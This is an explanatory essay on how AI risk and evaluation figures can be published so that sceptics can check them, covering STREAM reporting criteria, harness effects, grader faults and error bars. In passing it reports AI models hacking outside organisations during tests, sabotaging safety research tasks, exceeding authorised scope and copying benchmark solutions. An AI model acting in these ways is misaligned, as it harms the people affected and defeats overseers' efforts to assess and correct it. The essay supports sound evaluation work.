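# Publishing AI risk and harm estimates that sceptics can check

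## What is published about AI risk and harm, and why it is disputed

Companies that build artificial intelligence, government institutes, research nonprofits, campaign groups and forecasters all publish figures on its dangers. Some figures describe what a system did in a test, some count past damage, and others estimate the probability of future damage. The publisher of a figure is whoever issues it. A sceptical audience is one that doubts the publisher's motives or competence before reading the figure. In 2026 such readers are easy to find on every side of the argument.

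### Four kinds of claim

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do under stated conditions, and it usually produces a score. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) gives a typical score, a recorded success rate of 94.3% for a set of AI agents (models that act by operating software tools) on tasks from τ-bench, a widely used benchmark.

A developer also has to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. This judgement usually appears in the model report, a document on tests and risks that developers also call a system card or model card. It draws on evaluation scores, but somebody still has to decide how much danger is acceptable, and the developer can conclude that the model is not safe enough to release. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that many employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and of its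 rival Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

A harm estimate is a figure for harm that has already occurred. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies, a count that ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) repeats. This figure counts targets, so readers cannot use it to work out how many break-ins succeeded or how much money was lost.

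A risk estimate gives the probability or expected size of future harm. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). The newsletter Big Technology calls that risk "completely unquantifiable".

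Some of these claims are much more closely tied to data than others. Every run behind Chen's score is logged, whereas Hubinger's ten per cent is a personal judgement, so a reader has to ask for different things to check each one.

### Reproducible, and still wrong

"Checking" covers several activities, and the usual definitions come from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). A result is reproducible if others get the same result when they rerun the same analysis on the same data. If they have the original code, the match should often be nearly exact. In a replication, other people collect new data to see whether the finding holds. A replication can fail even if nobody made a mistake, because conditions may have differed between the two studies.

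"Auditable" is a broader term. A figure is auditable if its documentation lets a competent outsider with the necessary access trace it back to its data and test each step. That access may be private, so an auditable figure need not be public.

Reproducibility is the easiest of these to provide, but it proves less than it seems to, as Chen's 94.3% shows. In τ-bench, a language model plays a user with a request, and the agent has to satisfy the request by changing records in a database. A scoring function then compares the agent's database with the correct one. The function produces the correct version by resetting the database and carrying out a reference solution, but it never restores the agent's version afterwards.

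The benchmark's own software avoids this problem because it records the state of the agent's work before the reset. Chen's harness (the software around a model during a test) scored the work separately, after each session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the harness was comparing that solution with itself.

Of 4,320 recorded runs, 4,194 passed the database check. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, 2,883 passed. The success rate, which also requires certain text in the agent's replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The error had inflated the agents' success rates by different amounts, from 24 to 34 percentage points, and correcting it changed which agent ranked first.

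Recomputing the average from the stored results would have given 94.3% every time. A replication with fresh runs would also have gone wrong if the new team had used the same harness. Chen found the fault by testing the scorer itself, checking, for example, whether calling it alters the database and whether it passes a run in which the agent accomplished nothing. The correction was possible only because the agents' actions were still on file. The fault lay in how two pieces of software fitted together, which would not be visible in a table of results. Chen does not claim that the benchmark's own software inflates scores. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) comes with a script that reruns the paper's calculations, and describes a pass as establishing that the paper and its files agree, "not artifact correctness".

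### Trust and trustworthiness

Even if a publisher gets all this right, readers may not believe the figure. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which people conflate when they talk of "rebuilding trust". Readers decide whether to trust a publisher, but whether it is trustworthy depends on its competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand.

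O'Neill thinks that more trust is a poor aim, because people can trust someone dishonest, as the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff did. Anything that raises trust directly, such as a reassuring tone or a famous name, helps a swindler as much as an honest firm. A publisher can't make people trust it, but it can publish a correct figure with the evidence for it, so that readers have a reason to trust it or not. On this view, audit is worth having only to the extent that it supports and reveals trustworthiness.

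In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says she trusts the shop where she buys socks because it takes them back without questions. That policy makes the shop vulnerable to her. A publisher that gives critics its raw data does much the same, because they could use the data to embarrass it.

O'Neill argues that evidence that satisfies an expert may be useless to everyone else. Her example is the medical consent form, which a patient signs without understanding and which may leave the doctor less trusted than a short, honest explanation would have. In the lecture she adds that polls generally showed trust falling over the same decades in which institutions became more accountable. That claim deserves less weight, because in the TEDx talk she finds little sign in the polls of a general decline. Her distinction between what helps experts and what helps everyone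 else doesn't depend on the polls. A four-hundred-page model report could be fully auditable and still give an ordinary reader no usable basis for judging its claims.

### The dispute of 2026

Some readers suspect AI developers of exaggerating danger to sell their products or to obtain rules that shut out rivals. Others suspect that developers will understate danger when they assess their own products.

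In June 2026, Brennan (2026), in *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'*, reported Irish experts' doubts about the evidence for a warning that AI could escape human control. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three outside organisations during tests. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI issued a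 second round of appeals.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the education company Coursera, told NDTV Profit's audience in New Delhi that businesses had three incentives to stoke fear: it brings publicity, it persuades investors that the technology must be powerful, and it may persuade governments to restrict the free models that undercut paid ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made the last point about Amodei's November plan, which includes mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. In remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen, Sacks wrote that these are fixed costs that large laboratories can afford but makers of small custom models cannot. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers such as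 the military use of AI.

One objection to calling the warnings marketing is that they could hurt the companies. Big Technology argued in September that they invite hearings and pauses just when the companies need growth to justify their valuations, and that they could harm the planned stock market listings of both laboratories. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more.

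The companies have also made some sacrifices. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei said in November that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, a "very substantial" delay when leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart.

All this is strong evidence against a cynical stunt, but weaker evidence against the other versions. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 17% above the offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading. This followed two months of talk about the end of humanity. Nobody knows what the price would have been without the warnings, but there is little sign that they lowered it, as Big Technology thought they might. A cost to Anthropic would not refute Sacks either, because he argues that the rules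 would cost smaller rivals relatively more.

The better critics don't allege insincerity. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, whether or not anyone intends it. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe what they say, but denies that this gives anyone else a reason to believe it. He is right on that point, because a sincere estimate can still be wrong. Sincerity bears on honesty, which is one part of trustworthiness in O'Neill's account.

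Readers who fear that the risks are understated start from the same incidents. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters in September that outsiders cannot fully trust what the laboratories say about safety. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) gives his reasons. Companies run models internally with key safeguards switched off, and the evaluations they publish may not match how they use the models. Both companies have acknowledged that safeguards were missing in the hacking cases. A model report could therefore describe the public version of a model accurately but contain little information about the version that did the damage. Noah Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, makes a criticism that could support either side. "We've been told that the beast got out of the cage," he says in UW News' *Q&A* (2026), but not enough about what access, permissions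 and safeguards the system had.

The companies' figures are too high if they exaggerate the danger and too low if they whitewash it. Arguments about motive can't settle which is happening, because the same fact can support either suspicion. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that people read the developers' alarm as proof either of danger or that the companies want relief from a ruinously expensive race. One person can hold both suspicions. Smith's colleague Chirag Shah half agrees that the laboratories are using fear as a distraction, but also thinks the security threats are real.

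### Nobody is above suspicion

Campaigners and safety nonprofits cannot settle the matter either, because they have their own credibility problem. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the safety nonprofits as a small community in which two prominent voices are married to each other, and Karpf objects that nearly all of its members belong to a single intellectual movement, the Rationalists. Their figures can also change meaning when repeated. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, cites a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts for a median 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The AI Impacts question that Alexander quotes also covered "permanent and severe disempowerment", which people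 could survive, so a sceptic who looked up the wording could fairly object.

Readers may distrust governments' findings too. Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", while his administration tests some of the companies' models through a federal agency and AI drives much of the country's economic growth. A reader could reasonably wonder what that government would do with an alarming result. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, says that America's public interest regulators no longer function, and readers who agree will not be reassured by an official finding that AI is safe.

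Even a careful outside body can publish an estimate that sceptics cannot fully check. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. In November it reported that AI development there, as measured by test scores, was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from the AI models. METR takes no money from the laboratories, and it disclosed that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. But Anthropic blacked out the most important evidence as proprietary. OpenAI then published richer data on its own models and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure.

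The two results may both be right, since they concern different companies, but outsiders can't examine the evidence they would need to find out. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed people in the field, also asked for far more concrete evidence. They agree on this need, whereas the argument over motives has produced no agreement. Two questions remain: whether an outsider can check the figure, and whether being able to check it changes what a distrustful reader believes.

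## What a report must disclose for an evaluation result to be checked

Suppose a developer writes, "The model scored 60% on our virology test, below experts." An outsider can't check that sentence, and even if it is true, its meaning is unclear. The developer doesn't say which experts the model was compared with, how hard the questions were, or whether the tested model was the one the public can use or an earlier version.

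These details belong in the model report. The format goes back to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards". Many developers adopted the idea, but they had no common standard for describing tests of dangerous capabilities. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that bear on whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology.

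The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. The information must appear in the report itself, so details found only in a benchmark's original paper earn no credit. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise an evaluation only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

STREAM grades how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is. A report on a badly designed test can earn full marks if it gives outsiders the information they need to see the test's flaws, so a high mark is not evidence that a model is safe.

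### The six parts of STREAM

**Threat relevance.** The developer describes the attacker and the kind of weapon it is worried about, and the capability that the test measures. It gives a sample question and answer, with anything dangerous blacked out. It also states what score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether it chose that score before the test. Without a description of the threat, readers may take a test of textbook facts as evidence about laboratory skill. The developer can also call any result reassuring afterwards if the report doesn't state that score.

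**Test construction and grading.** Readers need the number of questions, the answer format, the scoring rule, and the qualifications of whoever wrote the answer key. If people or another AI model graded open-ended answers, the report should describe those graders and how well they agreed. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model would score about 90%, and readers would mistake the key's errors for the model's. Automated graders can also inflate scores, because some favour models from their own family.

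**Elicitation** is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. The developer should name the version it tested, the safeguards that were active, the prompts and tools it used, and the limits on computing power. Otherwise a low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refused to answer, or that the testers didn't try hard enough. Readers also can't assume that safeguards lower the score. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards did better on two tests than the version without them.

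**Model performance.** The report gives the average score, and often the best one too, with error bars and the number of runs. The best score matters because one good answer may be all an attacker needs, and an average can hide it. The developer also reports results under any other conditions it tested, or states that it tested none, because it could otherwise test several set-ups and publish only the most favourable result.

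**Baseline.** The report has to describe the people the model was compared with, how the developer recruited them, and what time, tools and incentives they had. "Below experts" could mean below 15 specialists with a day to work and a bonus for doing well, or below three colleagues who were tired when they took the test. A careless human test produces a low human score, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If a developer compares a model only with its own earlier models, readers can tell whether it has improved but not whether it has become dangerous.

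**Interpretation.** The developer must state its conclusion about risk, the evidence that counted most, and the results that would have changed that conclusion. It must also disclose its forecast for the near future, any serious disagreement among its staff, and how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. In some past releases, the team had only days or hours. A reader who doesn't know how short the review was may assume that the tests informed the release decision, when they may have had little influence on it.

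### The sentence rewritten

A version of the opening sentence that meets the standard might read as follows, with the prompts and settings in the report's appendix. All figures are fictitious.

> We wanted to know whether the model could guide a small group with undergraduate biology through the laboratory work of growing a known virus. We tested troubleshooting because it is a common obstacle in that work, though answering questions is easier than working at a bench. Before the test, we told a government institute that a score below 45%, the average for undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacked the skill, and that a higher score would call for further tests. Five virologists wrote 126 multiple-choice questions. Two others independently checked the answers, and we dropped six questions they disputed, then drew 80 of the remaining 120 at random. One of average difficulty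 reads: "A reaction to copy DNA yields nothing, although the control sample works. What is the most likely cause?" The answer is "Something in the test sample is blocking the reaction." We tested the released version, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a copy without that training, both with web search. We spent 60 hours improving the prompts but did not try to break the safeguards, because the copy had none. Over ten runs, the released version averaged 60% (95% confidence interval 49–71%), counting refusals as errors; it refused nine questions in a typical run. The copy averaged 67% (57–77%) and got 58 of 80 right in its best run. Without web search, its average fell by four points. Twelve virologists with doctorates, ten of them from Britain, averaged 66% (55–77%) on the same questions. We recruited them through a professional society. They had four hours and the internet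 but no AI tools, typically spent two to three minutes on a question, and could earn a bonus. We conclude that the model answers such questions about as well as experts, so we released it only with safeguards. This test and a laboratory trial with novices influenced that decision most. We would have held the model back if novices had succeeded twice as often with it as without it, a condition we gave the institute in advance. The safety team had two weeks with the results. One of its six members wanted a delay, because better prompts might add several points within months. The head of safety heard the argument and decided against a delay. We expect our next model, due in spring, to outscore the experts.

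The original sentence was accurate but misleading. The released version scored 60%, below the experts' 66%, because it refused to answer some questions. It got 48 of the 71 questions it attempted right, or 68%. Someone who got around the safeguards would have a model about as good as the experts, at least on this test.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

A description of elicitation is incomplete if it leaves out the harness, which supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of turn-based games whose rules the player must work out. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games.

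With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that the model could keep using its earlier work. The two top scores came at different reasoning settings, but this doesn't explain the gap, because Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with reasoning set to "none". The higher top score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

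When a score is quoted without its harness, people compare the wrong numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated widely beside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model tested with the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

A fairer comparison was available. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the official harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. Sol scored 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed old context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

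| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and context condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra leads Sol by about 55 percentage points in the left-hand column and 62 in the right-hand one. The widely circulated gap of 92 points came from comparing Astra's score in one column with Sol's in the other. The right-hand comparison is less exact because OpenAI ran Sol's test itself, and its set-up may have differed from ARC Prize's. Still, TNW's headline goes too far. The harness alone did not produce the 99.9%, since Sol had similar memory features and scored far lower.

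Astra's two figures measure different things, so neither is its "real" score. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both, with labels. Its co-founder François Chollet applies a rule that would be sensible for any publisher. He accepts a provider's own settings if the provider did not develop them for the benchmark and offers them to all its customers, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

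Even people who know that the harness matters can easily omit its name when they report a result. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, but the quotation doesn't name the harness. ARC Prize's own account identifies it as the Provider Adapter. It also defines the baseline as the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which excludes those who failed to finish.

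### How published reports fare

The closest test of real documents against STREAM is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). It grades the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that time and were written before STREAM existed. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, and all three authors settled disagreements together. They invited the companies to object before finishing.

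In the o3 report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies left out different things, so a report combining the best practice from all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, and fully met 8. None of the reports even partly met the other 7, which included providing sample questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

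The Gemini report shows how much an omission can matter. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, and that comparison showed steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model was ahead of experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. Their own comparison is flawed on the virology test, as they disclose, because the humans had taken a harder version than the model.

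The same virology test misled readers of the o3 report in another way. OpenAI asked for a single correct answer to each question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 looked no more capable. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to pick every correct answer. On that harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But readers had no way to know that o3 might have improved in ways the easier format didn't show.

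This is good evidence that the missing details matter, but weaker evidence about the state of the industry. It covers three reports that are more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. The three researchers also helped to write STREAM. They found that grading took some subjective judgement, but their paper doesn't give a figure for how often the two analysts agreed, although STREAM requires that figure when people grade a test.

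In a larger study, *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Mahule graded the support for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported (confidence interval 33.5% to 42.8%), and 20.1% had no substantiation. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. These documents are not a sample of the long reports that leading laboratories issue, so the 26.3% is not a finding about OpenAI or Anthropic. The confidence interval doesn't account for this limit.

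Even a detailed report may describe results that outsiders cannot repeat. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 review by a research centre, compared Anthropic's document with four of its earlier ones and with reports from OpenAI and Google. Several of the strongest benchmark results depended on internal test software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. By the time Simula published, Anthropic had shut down both models because of an American export-control order, so outsiders could not rerun even the simpler tests.

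Simula also objects to the emphasis in Anthropic's report, which put a reassuring headline above a finding by Britain's AI security institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's own summary gives this ratio without the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how common the behaviour is. Simula does credit Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with others and whether test material had leaked into the training data. But Anthropic disclosed less about leakage than it used to.

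### Missing reports, and what a grade can show

All these studies leave out companies that publish nothing. Reed and colleagues note that some companies had issued no model report for their flagship models in spring 2025, and that others gave too little detail to compare. Any average taken from published reports therefore makes the industry look better than it is.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) marks companies down for not disclosing information. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents up to 3 June and a survey that five companies answered. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got an F, with the comment that they offered "little to no substance to assess".

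An F of that kind means that outsiders have no basis for confidence, though the company may still have run tests. The institute admits that it often can't separate poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that tests carefully and publishes little could get a worse grade than one that tests carelessly and publishes a lot.

The index also measures more than disclosure. One indicator under "information sharing" is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. A sceptic could fairly object that the first rewards agreement with a political position and the second rewards cooperation with the grader. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their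 individual grades confidential, so outsiders can check only the last step of the arithmetic. That is enough to catch one error in OpenAI's overall grade, which is a C in the table but a C+ in the text. The table is right, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

Even a report published on launch day can be late for anyone worried about what the model might do inside the company. According to the index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing relates to its own use of its models, and it said that this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

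### Length and formal compliance

The rewritten example runs to more than 400 words for a single test, and a model report covers many tests. Critics say that checklists reward this sort of length, and that a company with enough staff can fill in every box and still tell readers very little.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent that by cutting items whose value to readers was unclear and replacing vague questions with specific ones. Asking whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, for example, gets a yes or a no instead of the general reassurances a company might offer if asked how it developed its test. They found that a few sentences are enough for many criteria, and that details shared by several tests need to appear only once.

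This deals with padding better than with formal compliance. On several criteria, a developer can earn full marks by explaining why it didn't do something. For example, if it never compared its automated grader with a human one, a brief explanation is enough. Other criteria apply only in some cases, such as when the developer has altered someone else's benchmark. People grading the report can't see an undisclosed alteration, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that such breaches may not affect the score.

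A fully disclosed result can also contain a plain error. Anyone describing Chen's faulty harness in good faith would have written that it compared the agent's database with the correct one, and could have ticked every box for the 94.3% result.

STREAM is more useful as a list of questions than as a score out of 28. The score gives a missing description of the graders' qualifications the same weight as a missing description of elicitation, even though the elicitation details could reverse the conclusion. A sceptical reader should look for omissions that could change the result and ask the publisher about them.

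The publisher may answer that the details are dangerous to disclose or commercially valuable. The *Issue Brief* on biological tests from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends sharing in-depth evaluation methods and fully specified threat models only within trusted networks. A company that followed this advice could fail some of STREAM's most important criteria, but STREAM waives the penalty if an independent body has seen the withheld details and attests to them.

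The standard is unfinished. McCaslin and colleagues called it version 1 and expected to revise it. Reed and colleagues were still using that version in October 2025, and there is no sign of a successor since. It would need adapting for cyberattacks and other dangers, and it offers only preliminary advice on uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is a separate project on a related subject. It avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show. For now there is little to report under either document. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed.

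## How to state the uncertainty in an evaluation score

STREAM asks developers for error bars, but an error bar calculated with the usual formula can be far too narrow. The formula covers only sampling error, which is the chance variation in which questions the test contains and how the model answers them on a given run.

### Sampling error

Take a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right. If the questions are independent of one another, the standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions is

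$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 50% to 70%. If many testers each drew their own 100 questions and did this calculation, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true success rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

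Questions are often not independent. A reading test may ask five questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage can miss all five. If the 100 questions form 20 groups of five, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 100 questions therefore provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. The margin widens from 10 points to about 17, and the interval runs from 43% to 77%.

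Social scientists have long corrected for such grouping, but publishers of AI scores mostly reported no error bars when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the methods for language models. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, found that the corrected standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Because the correction varies so much between tests, a publisher has to calculate it from its own data, and a reader needs to know the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

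Running the same questions again averages out the model's inconsistency, but it can't show how the model would do on different questions. How much that matters depends on what the score is claimed to measure. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider population of similar questions. NIST says that each needs its own method for calculating uncertainty.

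The margins of error for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can differ greatly. Miller uses the simplifying assumption that questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. Under that assumption, after ten runs on 100 questions, the margin is about 2.5 points for benchmark accuracy and about 6 points for generalized accuracy. Treating the thousand answers as independent gives about 3 points, which is wrong for both. Claims about danger nearly always need the wider margin, because attackers won't limit themselves to the questions on the test.

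NIST also recommends a more complex method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. In NIST's trial on 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method measured uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages did. That advantage depends on the statistical model fitting the data, so when a publisher uses this method, a sceptic also has to check the fit.

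A companion document from NIST's AI centre contains voluntary advice on running benchmarks. It was still a draft when researchers submitted Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). According to the trade publication Executive Gov, under the draft, evaluators should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid generalising a result beyond what the benchmark covers.

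### Comparing two models

If a second model gets 50 of the same 100 questions right, the first model leads by 10 points. The simplest way to estimate the standard error of that lead is to combine the two models' standard errors as √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which gives 7 points. The 95% interval then runs from −4 to +24 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

This calculation ignores that both models faced the same questions. Suppose both got the same 48 questions right and missed the same 38, while only the first model got another 12 right and only the second got the remaining 2. Only those last 14 questions distinguish the models, and they heavily favour the first. The standard error of the average per-question difference is 3.6 points, so the interval now runs from +3 to +17, and the lead is hard to attribute to chance.

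This gain in precision, which Miller calls "free", is available only to someone who has the results for each question, or at least the correlation between the two models' scores. If two developers publish only averages and standard errors, an outsider has to use the less precise calculation and may dismiss a real difference as noise.

### When a test finds no failures

The standard error formula is misleading when a model never misbehaves in n trials. The observed failure rate is 0, so the standard error is also 0, which implies certainty. It is better to calculate how high the true failure rate could be before n clean trials in a row would be surprising. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the "rule of three". A hundred clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about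 3%, and a thousand with up to about 0.3%.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra in "0% of cases". Zero failures in 30 trials would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%, while zero in 3,000 would lower that limit to 0.1%. Either would be a big improvement on 48%, but the two limits have very different consequences for a model that millions of people use. These limits also assume independent trials. If 3,000 runs repeat the same ten scenarios, the result is only weak evidence of how the model would behave in others.

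### What the error bar leaves out

All these formulas assume that every answer was marked correctly. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, as in the earlier example, a perfect model's interval on 10,000 questions runs from 89.4% to 90.6%, which excludes its true score of 100%. Adding more questions of the same quality narrows the interval around the wrong score.

Larger-scale errors turned up in 2026 in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the final count at 42% of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, which left 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath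 v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar. The old scores had therefore ranked models roughly correctly but made AI look further from solving the whole set than it was. Epoch keeps the old version available with a list of changes, but only 12 problems are public, so outsiders can check few of the corrections.

It is harder to tell whether errors in coding tests raise or lower the score. SWE-bench Pro takes tasks from the history of real software projects and uses automated tests to decide whether a model's code works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it to replace an older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.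 An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working under a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers, five to a task, identified 249 (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

Some faults lower scores, because the instructions mislead or the tests require details that the instructions never mentioned. Other faults raise scores, because the tests check too little and let incomplete work through. The best models had reached 80.3%. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, only 66% to 73% are sound, so at least 8 points of a score of 80.3% came from broken tasks by the agents' count, and at least 14 by the engineers'. A model may have passed those tasks with incomplete work, by guessing an unstated requirement, or by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of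 popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' own records. Sampling error on 731 tasks is about 3 points either way, which is much less than the points from broken tasks.

Grader errors do the same damage. Chen's 94.3% came from 4,320 runs, so the simple formula would have given it a margin of error of less than one point either side, but the corrected figure was 29 points lower. A publisher can adjust for grader errors if it knows how often they occur, which requires people to mark a sample of the answers independently. For example, if an automated grader rejects 10% of good answers and accepts 5% of bad ones, a recorded 60% means a true rate of about 65%, since 0.90 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% ≈ 60%.

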